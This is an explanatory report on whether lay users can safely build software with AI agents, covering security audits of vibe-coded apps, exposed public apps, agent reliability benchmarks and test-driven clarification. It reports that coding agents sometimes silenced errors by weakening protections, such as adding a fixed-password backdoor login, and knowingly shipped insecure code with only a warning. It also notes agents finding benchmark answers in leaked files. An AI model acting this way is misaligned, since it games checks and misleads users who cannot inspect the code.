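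For longer use, Vitenko averaged the edits from 35 places in a single solution into one fixed direction, N. The system, called VERS, then adds N at paragraph breaks throughout the reasoning:

new state = h + α × ‖h‖ × N

Here h is the current state, ‖h‖ is its size, and α sets the strength of the change. No one has to read or edit a description any longer. The same direction is used for every problem, and its effect did not wear off in long answers.

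On a test of 1,319 school maths problems, VERS shortened the model's output by 45.8%, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On a harder set, output shrank by 31.3% and accuracy fell by about 3 points. On competition problems, tested with models of four sizes, output shrank by only 11 to 23% and accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Hard problems probably need more of the checks that VERS removes. Vitenko tried to keep the useful checks, but neither of his two methods gave a better balance between length and accuracy.

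An ordinary instruction did almost as well. Asking the model to solve problems concisely and avoid repetition, as Vitenko did, saved 34.9% on the school problems with almost no loss of accuracy. On the harder part of that test, the same instruction raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while VERS made no clear difference.

The descriptions are also a weak basis for correcting a model's reasoning. Vitenko's autoencoder scored 0.63 for reconstructing activations on web and chat text but only 0.30 on reasoning (1 would be perfect). One description correctly indicated that the model had just found a contradiction, but the quotation included as evidence appeared nowhere in the solution. Vitenko also didn't test whether the descriptions were necessary, so hand-written sentences about checking and continuing might have produced much the same direction.

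The secretary therefore couldn't use VERS yet. It needs access to a model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the main chatbots don't give their customers, and somebody has to train an autoencoder first. Vitenko tested it only on maths problems and one family of models. He also changed a general habit, whereas the secretary wants to correct a particular decision, such as sending the inhaler message to "Payments". To correct that decision, the description would have to contain the reason for it, but when Karvonen and colleagues checked such descriptions against experiments, very few named the cause.

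## Can lay users tell whether the result is right and safe?

A user can correct a fault only after somebody notices it. People who think plain language is enough expect users to notice faults by running the program, which works for faults that show up on the screen. The worst fault in the trip app might never show up there, because it affects what the app sends to people who don't use it in the expected way.

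### What a trial run leaves out

A web app runs on at least two computers. The page runs on the parent's phone, while a server, usually a hosting company's computer, holds the data. The faulty trip app sent every child's medical notes to the phone and hid most of them. Suppose an agent improves the app so that the page requests only one child's notes. When a mother logs in, her phone now requests the notes for child 17 and receives nothing else.

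If the server doesn't check who is making each request, the notes are still open to anyone. A stranger can send the same request with 18 in place of 17, then 19, and so on, without opening the page. The server has to enforce the rule because people can change whatever runs on their own phones. But the secretary's test login looks the same whether the page hides the notes, the page requests only one child's notes, or the server refuses improper requests.

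More test logins would catch some faults. If a fault affects one family in a hundred, a trial with 20 randomly chosen families will miss it with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The secretary would need about 300 families for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ordinary logins would never reveal the open server, though, because honest parents don't send requests with altered numbers.

A program can also run smoothly and give a wrong answer. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, Uddin (2026) had three models write 450 short programs for construction safety, such as calculators for how much clear space a worker needs below them to survive a fall. About 85% of the programs ran, but about 45% of those gave wrong results without any error message. This means more than a third of all the programs seemed to work but were wrong.

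Current models would probably do better, since Uddin used small, older ones such as GPT-4o-Mini. An AI wrote the requests, imitating managers, foremen and labourers, and another AI judged the results with some help from human experts. The models often invented missing measurements, but Uddin had told them to fill in realistic values for anything the request left out.

### What people say about checking

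Lay users seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed vibe coders recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. After removing incomplete and implausibly fast responses, they had 162 participants in three equal groups. Non-developers had no programming training or professional experience, novices had done tutorials, courses or small projects, and professionals worked with code in their jobs or research.

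The three groups held similar views of the code's quality, with no statistically significant difference on any of the six statements about it. All three tended to agree that the code was useful for quick prototypes but often flawed.

Their answers about checking differed in some ways. The table shows the median answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, in brief | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
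|---|---|---|---|
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review it carefully before use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I trust it even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I ask the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

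Only the last two rows contain significant differences. When asked separately how often they checked code before using it, about 45% of the professionals said always and about 45% of the novices said often. The non-developers tended to choose lower frequencies, and they were the only group in which anyone said never.

Non-developers in the survey said they tested or reviewed the code about as carefully as professionals did, so the survey doesn't show that they are generally careless. But the same answer may describe different activities. A professional can read the code, while a non-developer presumably tries out the app, which wouldn't reveal an open server.

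Fawzy and colleagues found that people who spent more hours a week writing code without AI checked AI-written code more often. Once the analysis included these hours and people's use of vibe coding, it no longer mattered which group they belonged to. Hours spent vibe coding made no clear difference to how often people checked, and 46% of the non-developers never coded in any other way. If these patterns reflect cause and effect, lay users won't start checking more often just by vibe coding more.

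These findings are all self-reported, and some people may have exaggerated how careful they were. Some also changed how they classified their own experience. Of 96 people asked twice, about four weeks apart, 25 gave a different answer the second time, though only one switched between non-developer and professional. Fawzy and colleagues suspect that people can notice risks without being able to act on them, but they present this as a hypothesis for studies that observe behaviour.

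The survey also asked about AI-written code in general, and people may be warier of that than of their own app. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which users rated AI-generated code as more secure than it was, and another study in which people without formal training often missed errors even after an explicit warning. They know of no study that has measured whether this overconfidence is greater among beginners.

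### Two hundred apps on the open web

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined apps that people had put online. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces left by two tools. For example, Claude Code creates a settings folder called `.claude`, and Lovable names itself as the author in the web page. They found 74,800 projects, then removed tutorials, very small or very large projects, and those with little documentation.

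The researchers counted a project as vibe-coded if AI wrote the first version, made at least 90% of the later changes and wrote at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 apps, 96% of them web apps. Half of the projects took 8.4 days or less from the first saved change to the last. The researchers found 984 web apps with a working public address and randomly chose 200 to audit.

They used AI to search for flaws and people to confirm them:

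1. Two coding agents each audited every app with two different sets of security instructions. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports.
2. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped flaws that AI hadn't introduced, leaving 2,125 candidates.
3. Another agent traced each candidate through the code and tried to trigger it harmlessly in the live app. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers independently checked the rest against the code and the website, keeping a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

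The final count was 1,186 flaws. Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one flaw, and the median among those apps was six. The researchers rated 18% of the flaws critical and 47% high in severity.

The most common kind of flaw was broken access control, which lets people reach data or functions that should be closed to them. It accounted for 339 flaws and affected 64% of the apps. Injection, in which an attacker enters text that the program treats as a command, affected 54%. Failures to verify users' identities affected 51.5%. About three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in code on the server, so users can't see them by looking at the page.

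The trip app's fault is therefore common. Broken access control in one healthcare provider's app exposed a large amount of customer information. Deng and colleagues also mention an official vulnerability record from 2025 about sites built with Lovable. The sites' databases had inadequate rules about which records each person could read, so people could read other users' data without logging in.

The researchers then examined how each flaw had arisen. More than half (55.5%) broke a security rule that the request hadn't mentioned, such as checking permissions on the server. These rules often don't affect anything a user can see, so the app seems finished without them. Other flaws arose while someone was testing or changing the app:

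- **Quick repairs.** In 100 cases, the agent got rid of an error by weakening a protection. One app had trouble with its login service, so the agent added a second way in with a fixed password.
- **Partial changes.** In 110 cases, a protection covered only part of the app. One agent made a new set of functions require a key but left 11 older ones open.
- **Unfinished work.** In 50 cases, temporary code went live. One login page accepted an email address without checking the password, beside a note to add the check later.

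The quick repairs are especially worrying for someone who judges an app by running it. If the secretary pastes in a login error and the login then works, she'll think the agent has fixed the problem, though it may have just removed the security check.

The 91% figure covers only apps that had public code and were built with one of two tools. We can't tell from how the apps were selected whether their makers could program, and Claude Code is popular with professionals. Some of the apps may also have been demonstrations with invented data, where a flaw would harm nobody.

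### Apps that anyone could open

An app can leak data even when its code is correct, if its owner publishes it to everyone by mistake. In May 2026, RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, reported finding 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company data. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), one was a school's app with lesson recordings, student information and a teacher's schedule. Axios independently checked several other apps, including one containing a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another containing a British cabinet supplier's unedited customer conversations.

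RedAccess said some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The companies disputed that this was a security failure. Replit's chief executive said public apps are meant to be open to anyone, and users can make theirs private with one click. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable and Base44 also complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the web addresses they needed to investigate.

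A similar dispute followed in November 2026 over apps made with Grok, the AI assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI. Cybernews' *Grok's security blind spot exposed users and Musk's company secrets* reports that the security firm Claroc found 37,571 working apps, 35,578 of which opened without a login. TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount of confidential data* says most were harmless, such as games and calculators. About one in ten contained sensitive personal or business information, and Claroc rated the exposure high or critical for about 2%. One app held the results of 3,784 medical examinations of workers at a Peruvian construction company.

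The company said that apps stay private until their creators choose to share them. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* reports that Claroc found the sharing menu defaulted to "Anyone with the link", so users had to change the setting to restrict access further. The links contained random words that made them hard to guess, but public records of internet addresses listed them, so strangers could find an app even if its owner had never sent anyone the link.

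This wasn't only a problem for beginners. At least 24 of the open apps came from employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X, and some contained confidential business plans. An open app is also easier to check for than a flaw on the server. The secretary can open her app's address in a private browser window, without logging in. If she sees the list of children, so can anyone else with the address. A login page is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the server checks each request.

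### Would people have written safer software?

None of this shows that AI made software less safe, because programmers also write insecure code. Broken access control affected 64% of the apps Deng and colleagues studied, compared with 3.74% of those in data from OWASP, an organisation that tracks security risks in web apps. Deng and colleagues cite the OWASP figure but warn against comparing the two directly, because the apps and the methods of finding flaws were so different. Four AI audits followed by attempts to trigger each flaw would probably find more problems in any software than a routine scan would.

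*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* used 186 tasks from real open-source projects. A coding agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, produced working code for 57% of them but secure code for only 11.8%. The researchers chose tasks for which human programmers had originally written insecure code, so the test can't show that people would have done better.

*VibeGuard* (2026) cites a comparison by CodeRabbit that found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated code as in human-written code. Apiiro studied very large companies and reported that vibe coding made engineers four times as productive but led to ten times as many security issues. If both of Apiiro's figures are right, there were about 2.5 times as many issues for the same amount of work. Both firms sell security tools, so they benefit from concern about AI-written code. Apiiro's figures also come from professional engineers, so we can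 learn little from them about lay users such as a school secretary.

A fair test would audit similar small apps built by AI and by people in the same way, and none of these studies did that. But without AI, the secretary would probably have kept the paper slips, so a professional's app may be the wrong comparison for hers. Someone would have to get into the office to read the slips, whereas a stranger could get several hundred children's medical notes from an open server in a few seconds.

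### Asking another AI to check

Defenders of vibe coding can reply that a user who can't read code can have another AI read it. Engadget's *5 safety practices to know before vibe coding* advises beginners who can't get a professional to review their app to ask the AI to look for weaknesses in its own work, and then to ask other models. It also lists tools made for this purpose, including Claude Code Security and Codex Security.

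The audit by Deng and colleagues is good evidence that AI can find such flaws. Their method found 95.7% of the listed flaws in Juice Shop, an app with a maintained list of known flaws. Two outside security researchers also examined 20 of the vibe-coded apps without seeing the audit's results, and found nothing it had missed. By a rule of thumb, no misses in 20 apps means, with 95% confidence, that such a review would find a missed flaw in fewer than 3/20, or 15%, of apps. The audit may still have missed some flaws, because outside experts can overlook them too.

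The researchers confirmed 92% (1,186) of the 1,287 reported flaws that remained after the agent had tried to trigger them in the live apps. The review took an average of about 39 minutes of computing time per app, which isn't prohibitively slow.

A lay user is unlikely to set up anything like this. The 800 audits produced about 14 reports each on average, and many were false alarms or duplicates of reports from other audits. After the duplicates were merged, only 56% of the remaining reports were real, and it took another agent and two people with security expertise to identify which ones. The secretary would have to decide which warnings mattered, or tell the agent to fix them all and risk new faults from unnecessary repairs.

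Simply asking the same agent to check its work seems to help very little. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each app to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran each version of the request three times:

| Change to the request or the agent | How often the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None: a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
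| Ask for code that is "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Give the agent a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Ask for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Ask it to "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Write a detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Use a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Use a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |

Asking for a review prevented only four of the 54 failures, which could easily be chance. Asking for production-ready code prevented more than half, and that request takes no technical knowledge. The stronger model did no better than the middle one. Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment. A lay user who copies technical wording from an expert's prompt could therefore end up with a less secure app. The percentages cover only the flaw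 the researchers were looking for, so an app that avoided it could have had others.

In about a fifth of the failures, the agent recognised the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of fixing it. The user then has to decide what to do. A warning about "missing row-level security" would have been accurate for the Lovable databases, but the secretary may not know that it means strangers can read the notes. Engadget tells beginners to ask for this protection by name, along with "parameterized" queries, so even simple advice can assume a lot of technical vocabulary.

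There is little evidence on whether lay users run dedicated security reviews or understand the results. The non-developers in Fawzy and colleagues' survey said they asked the AI to find or fix its own mistakes, but the question didn't distinguish a security audit from pasting in an error message. When asked what would make AI-written code safer to use, respondents in all three groups wanted features such as plain explanations and automatic warnings about bugs.

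A demonstration might be easier to understand than a list of flaws. The secretary could create two invented families and have a second agent log in as one parent and try to get the other child's notes from the server, both through the page and by bypassing it. If the agent gets the notes, she can see that the app is unsafe without technical knowledge. A failed attempt is less informative because the agent may have overlooked a way in. Only a machine-checked proof could rule out a given kind of access. Deng and colleagues advise people to treat generated apps as prototypes and not casually open them to real users, since none of the changes they tested removed every flaw.

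A reviewer applying general security rules could find that the server sends notes to strangers, because hardly any app should do that. But it would have no reason to flag the barred father's login unless someone had told it about the court order.

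## How fast have ease of use and predictability improved?

Many of the experiments described so far used models that are now at least a generation old, so defenders of plain language can argue that the faults will disappear as the tools improve. Sceptics have heard similar promises since about 1960 and expect slow progress. The two sides often mean different things by progress. Asking a computer for a program has become far easier, but it is less clear that people can predict what they'll get.

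### From COBOL to if-this-then-that

The committee that designed COBOL in 1959 and 1960 wanted novices to be able to write it and managers to be able to read it. Jean Sammet, a committee member, described this aim in a history excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*. She admitted that the committee gave little thought to how easy the language was to learn and never tested whether it was easy to read.

COBOL's English wording spared people the mathematical notation of other languages. But Shneiderman pointed out in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science* (1985) that "the semantics of programming are at least as challenging as the syntax". A manager could know every word in a program and still misunderstand what it did. For example, a full stop marked the end of an IF statement, and programmers often overlooked it. Suppose a program says, in effect, "If the fee is unpaid, send a reminder.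 Remove the child from the list." The first full stop ends the IF statement, so the program removes every child, including those whose parents have paid.

Spreadsheets, starting with VisiCalc in 1979, were a much bigger step for lay users. People could type a formula, see the result at once, and watch it change when they changed a number. They also made many mistakes. Raymond Panko collected audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using and found that nearly nine in ten contained errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson later audited 50 spreadsheets and found errors in roughly 1 to 2% of the formulas, depending on what counted as an error. If each formula independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has a 13% chance of having no errors (0.99²⁰⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance of having none is probably higher.

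Fourth-generation languages, which software companies promoted heavily in the 1980s, let people describe the result they wanted instead of the steps for producing it. People often include SQL, the standard language for querying databases, in this group. A valid SQL query can still compute something other than what the user intended. If the school secretary combines a table of trip fees with a table of parents and adds up the fees, a child with two listed parents appears twice, so the query counts that child's fee twice. The total is then too high, though nothing on the screen looks wrong.

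Later, services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let users build a rule by choosing a trigger and an action from menus. Blase Ur and colleagues tested this kind of programming with 226 people in 2014 and found that beginners quickly learned to make rules with several triggers or actions. But Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak found in 2015 that people interpreted such rules inconsistently. For example, with the rule "If the door is open and it is after six, turn on the light," if someone opens the door at 5:55 and leaves it open, some people will expect the light to come on at six, and others will expect it to stay off until the door next opens.

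All these tools made programs easier to write without making computers less predictable. A spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong total every time, so once somebody finds the mistake, they can fix it permanently.

### What Brooks thought no tool could remove

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, explained in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) why new programming tools tend to disappoint. He distinguished the accidental difficulties of expressing a program in a form that a machine accepts from the essential difficulties of working out what the program should do and how its parts fit together. He thought the hardest part of making software was deciding exactly what to build, partly because clients usually don't know what they want.

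His argument has a simple mathematical form. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the work, removing them completely makes the work faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

To make people ten times as productive, a tool would have to remove nine-tenths of the work. Google's tool built the school-trips app from Bucharest in ten minutes, compared with about four hours by hand, but testing took more than 24 hours. If the handmade version had needed as much testing, the tool would have cut the total time only from about 28 hours to about 24.

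Tools can still help with the essential difficulties. Brooks himself recommended making quick prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted, and vibe coding a prototype takes very little effort. Language models can also ask questions. In the experiment with incomplete Upwork requests, questioning the client recovered more than half of what the models had lost.

Ease of use has improved very quickly since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Users no longer need a notation, a menu or a list of permitted words, and they get some help in deciding what to build. But all the older tools guaranteed that the same instruction would do the same thing every time, and users have lost that guarantee. For example, an agent that sorts the secretary's email may handle the same message differently on Monday and Tuesday.

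### Fifteen models, five tries at each task

The most thorough attempt to measure this problem is Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It borrows from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers care about how a system fails as well as how often. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, covering 24 months of releases up to mid-2026. They ran the models as agents on two benchmarks:

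- **GAIA** has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps.
- **τ-bench** simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the requests, made the agents' tools fail at random, and changed details such as the format of dates. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

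They grouped their twelve measures under four headings:

| Quality | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated tries have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy the agent keeps when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence indicates how likely it is to have succeeded |
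| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does |

Predictability has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, because consistency and robustness, which also affect what a user can expect, are measured separately. The overall reliability score averages these three qualities. The researchers report safety on its own because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For the outcomes of repeated tries, they use the formula

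consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of tries at a task that succeed. The score is then averaged over all the tasks.

| Success rate | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.0 − 1)² | 0 |
| 0.8 | (1.6 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | (1.8 − 1)² | 0.64 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1, just like one that always succeeds, because the formula measures only whether the outcome repeats. Using only five tries also inflates the scores a little. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, because five tries cannot split evenly.

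An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is still likely to make a mistake over repeated use. Suppose the secretary has an agent send the trip leader an updated list of medical needs every week for eight weeks. If each list has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Another agent might also average 90% by handling nine kinds of task perfectly and always failing at a tenth. That agent would be much easier to work with, since the secretary could learn to do the tenth kind herself.

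### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, gives the scores for all 15 agents, including later models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that were not in the first version of the study. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. This table compares the two agents at the ends of the accuracy range:

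| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range across all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.67–0.99 |

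Accuracy has improved more than reliability, but the raw scores make the difference look larger than it is. A weak agent can get a high reliability score by failing consistently, so reliability has less room to rise. It's fairer to compare how much closer each measure has come to a perfect score. Between the five least accurate agents and the five most accurate, the average failure rate falls from 67% to 23%, a drop of about two-thirds. The average gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls from 0.27 to 0.15, a drop of a little under half.

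Progress also depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench but hardly any on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than the models they replaced but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from one try to the next.

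Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right, improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. But a well-calibrated agent may still not show its user which results to check. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence after every task, its confidence is accurate on average but is the same for successes and failures. Agents' ability to tell the two apart improved somewhat on τ-bench, but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. This ability is more useful to the secretary than calibration, because she has time to check only a few of the messages her assistant sorts.

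The newest agents also broke far fewer of the airline's rules than earlier ones did, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violations.

Most agents coped well when a tool failed or a data format changed, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. A score of 0.84, for example, means that an agent that completed 75 of 100 tasks with the original wording would complete about 63 with the new wording. The effect was larger on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead an agent to an entirely different search, while an airline booking leaves fewer ways to go wrong.

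### Results from autumn 2026

The tracker doesn't yet include the strongest models of autumn 2026, but other researchers have run some of them several times on the same tasks. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 changes to make in large software projects, with five tries at each. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
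|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 |

The researchers work for Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers, and they chose tasks that are hard for current models. Results vary most on tasks at the edge of what a model can do, so the gap should be smaller on easier work. Still, the best model depends on the user. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, which suits a programmer who can run it five times and pick the version that works. A lay user who can't tell which version is right may be better off with GPT-6 Astra, which more often solved a task on every attempt.

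*OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests agents on programming inside a game engine, reports a similar gap. The share of tasks solved was about 31 percentage points lower when agents had to succeed in all five tries instead of at least one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results varied on 18% to 46% of repeated tasks, depending on the model. The average scores barely moved because the better and worse results cancelled out. A company could therefore report a steady average for an agent that often gives users different results.

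*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the Princeton measures to five OpenAI models that had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. More encouragingly, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent, though the sample was small. However, the agents reported an average confidence of only 32.1% while succeeding in 93% of their runs, and their ratings were no better than guessing at separating successes from failures. The improvement in calibration that the Princeton team found evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of work.

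### Doubts about the measures

The Princeton team corrected its consistency measure after four readers pointed out an error. In the first version of the study, the formula gave a task a score of zero unless all five tries had the same outcome, which made the agents look much less consistent than they were. The team also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file they could access or from websites that had copied the benchmark. It closed these loopholes for the final version.

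Other choices are open to argument. An outside review on PREreview, a site for comments on early versions of papers, points out that equal weights won't suit every use. A bank, for instance, would care far more about broken rules than about varying costs. The review also asks whether some of the measures overlap, which would make the total count the same strength twice, and questions the use of an AI judge to rate harm, since the judge may be unreliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the broader complaint that researchers often report an AI judge's rate of agreement with people without allowing for agreement by chance. These are good reasons to put more weight on the separate measures than on the overall score. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choices are partly subjective.

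Some of the apparent sensitivity to rewording may also come from how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 different wordings. With a rigid marking method, one small model, Gemma 2, scored between 25% and 90% on a science test, depending on the wording. When another model judged each answer by its meaning, most of this variation disappeared. GAIA marks short answers against a key, so some of the drop there could come from right answers that were marked wrong because they took an unexpected form.

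But this can't explain everything. When people marked a sample of the answers from the study by Hua and colleagues, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some wordings and a wrong one under others. The models were also older than most in the Princeton study, and answered questions instead of acting as agents. An agent that misreads a request at the start can build many later steps on the mistake.

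### When a slow rise is enough

A tool can improve slowly and still become dependable for a particular job. People stop checking a tool when its failures become rare enough, and a small rise in the success rate can make a large difference to long runs of work:

| Success rate for each task | Chance of 8 successes in a row | Chance of 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
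| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Between the first row and the second, the success rate rises by only nine percentage points, but a set of eight weekly lists goes from probably containing a mistake to probably containing none. This is a strong reason not to judge progress by the slope of a graph. Different jobs also therefore become safe to hand over at different times. Sorting email is easier than most GAIA tasks, so an agent with a mediocre benchmark score might already do it well enough.

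In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of their study, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider this reply and accept that unpredictable failures might not matter if they were rare enough. For agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they put the necessary success rate at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They point out that if the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think that going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They didn't measure this, and they accept that they could be wrong.

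A lower success rate is good enough when someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. Whether a lay user can check the work depends on what the agent produces. The secretary can check a draft letter to parents, so an occasional bad draft takes up a few minutes of her time. She can't check the code that protects the medical notes, so in practice the agent that writes it is working on its own, even if she approves every step.

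She also needs a way to tell whether a tool has become dependable enough. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing begins and keeping the measures separate, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The secretary could run a similar test on old emails whose correct folders she knows. If her assistant sorted 100 of them without a mistake, she could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 3%. To be equally confident that it was below 0.1%, she would need it to sort about 3,000 without a mistake. She would have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the model.

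## What reliable communication would require

To be dependable, the secretary's assistant would have to settle what she means before it acts, explain itself in ways that help her predict it, and keep to her corrections. Sorting 3,000 old emails without a mistake would show her that it is dependable, but wouldn't give it these abilities. She would also need checks she can understand and, since any of these measures can fail, a way to limit the damage. Researchers have built or designed a partial version of each, though mostly for programmers or for small experiments.

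### Asking about cases instead of wording

Read-backs can leave out the choice that matters, and so can restated steps like those in grounded abstraction matching. The choice is harder to overlook when the system gives a specific example of one person doing one thing and asks whether the result is right.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system of this kind for short programs, called TiCoder. It works in four steps:

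1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request, and several tests. Each test is an input with a proposed output.
2. The system runs every program on every test.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the user's answer, then asks about another test if necessary.

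The score for choosing a test is

score = smaller group / larger group

where one group contains the programs that produce the proposed output and the other contains those that don't. A score of 1 means that either answer will remove half of the programs. A score of 0 means that all the programs agree, so the question would be a waste of time.

Suppose a model has written five versions of the trip app, which differ in who can open a child's medical notes:

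- **A:** anyone who logs in
- **B:** anyone on the child's contact list
- **C:** every parent on the school's record
- **D:** only parents who live at the child's address
- **E:** every parent on the record, unless it lists a court order against them

| Test case | Versions that show the notes | Versions that refuse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother opens the notes of the son who lives with her | A, B, C, D, E | None | 0 |
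| A mother opens another family's notes | A | B, C, D, E | 0.25 |
| A grandmother on the contact list opens her grandson's notes | A, B | C, D, E | 0.67 |
| A father who lives elsewhere opens his daughter's notes | A, B, C, E | D | 0.25 |
| The same father tries after a court has barred him | A, B, C | D, E | 0.67 |

The first case is much like the secretary's own trial login, and every version handles it the same way. If the system asks about the barred father and she answers that the app should refuse him, that rules out A, B and C. The remaining two versions treat the father with no court order differently. She answers that he should see the notes, which leaves E, so she has settled the rule with two answers and without reading any code.

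This works only if the model generates the right cases. Without version E and the case of the barred father, her answers to the other questions would leave version C, which lets him in. The question about a father who lives elsewhere might still remind her of the court order, which is an advantage of using concrete cases. A question is worth asking only when a misreading would probably cause more trouble than answering it would, so the system shouldn't go through every case it can generate.

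### Fifteen programmers and one wrong answer

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, 11 of whom had used Python for more than five years. Each programmer did three tasks, and in each task had to pick the one correct program from a set of five or decide that none was right. The other four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5. The programmers had no help on one task. On another, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and on the third, they supplied the correct outputs for two tests. On both of the tasks with tests, the system removed the programs whose outputs conflicted with their answers.

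| Help from the system | Correct choices | Reported mental load (0 to 100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 | 5 min 28 s |
| Judge two proposed outputs | 84% | 28 | 4 min 44 s |
| Supply two outputs | 64% | 30 | 4 min 14 s |

Judging outputs led to a statistically significant improvement, and both kinds of help significantly reduced mental load. The improvement from supplying outputs was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in time.

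One task shows why asking users to supply an output is riskier than asking them to approve one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some people might also have approved 3 if the system had proposed it.

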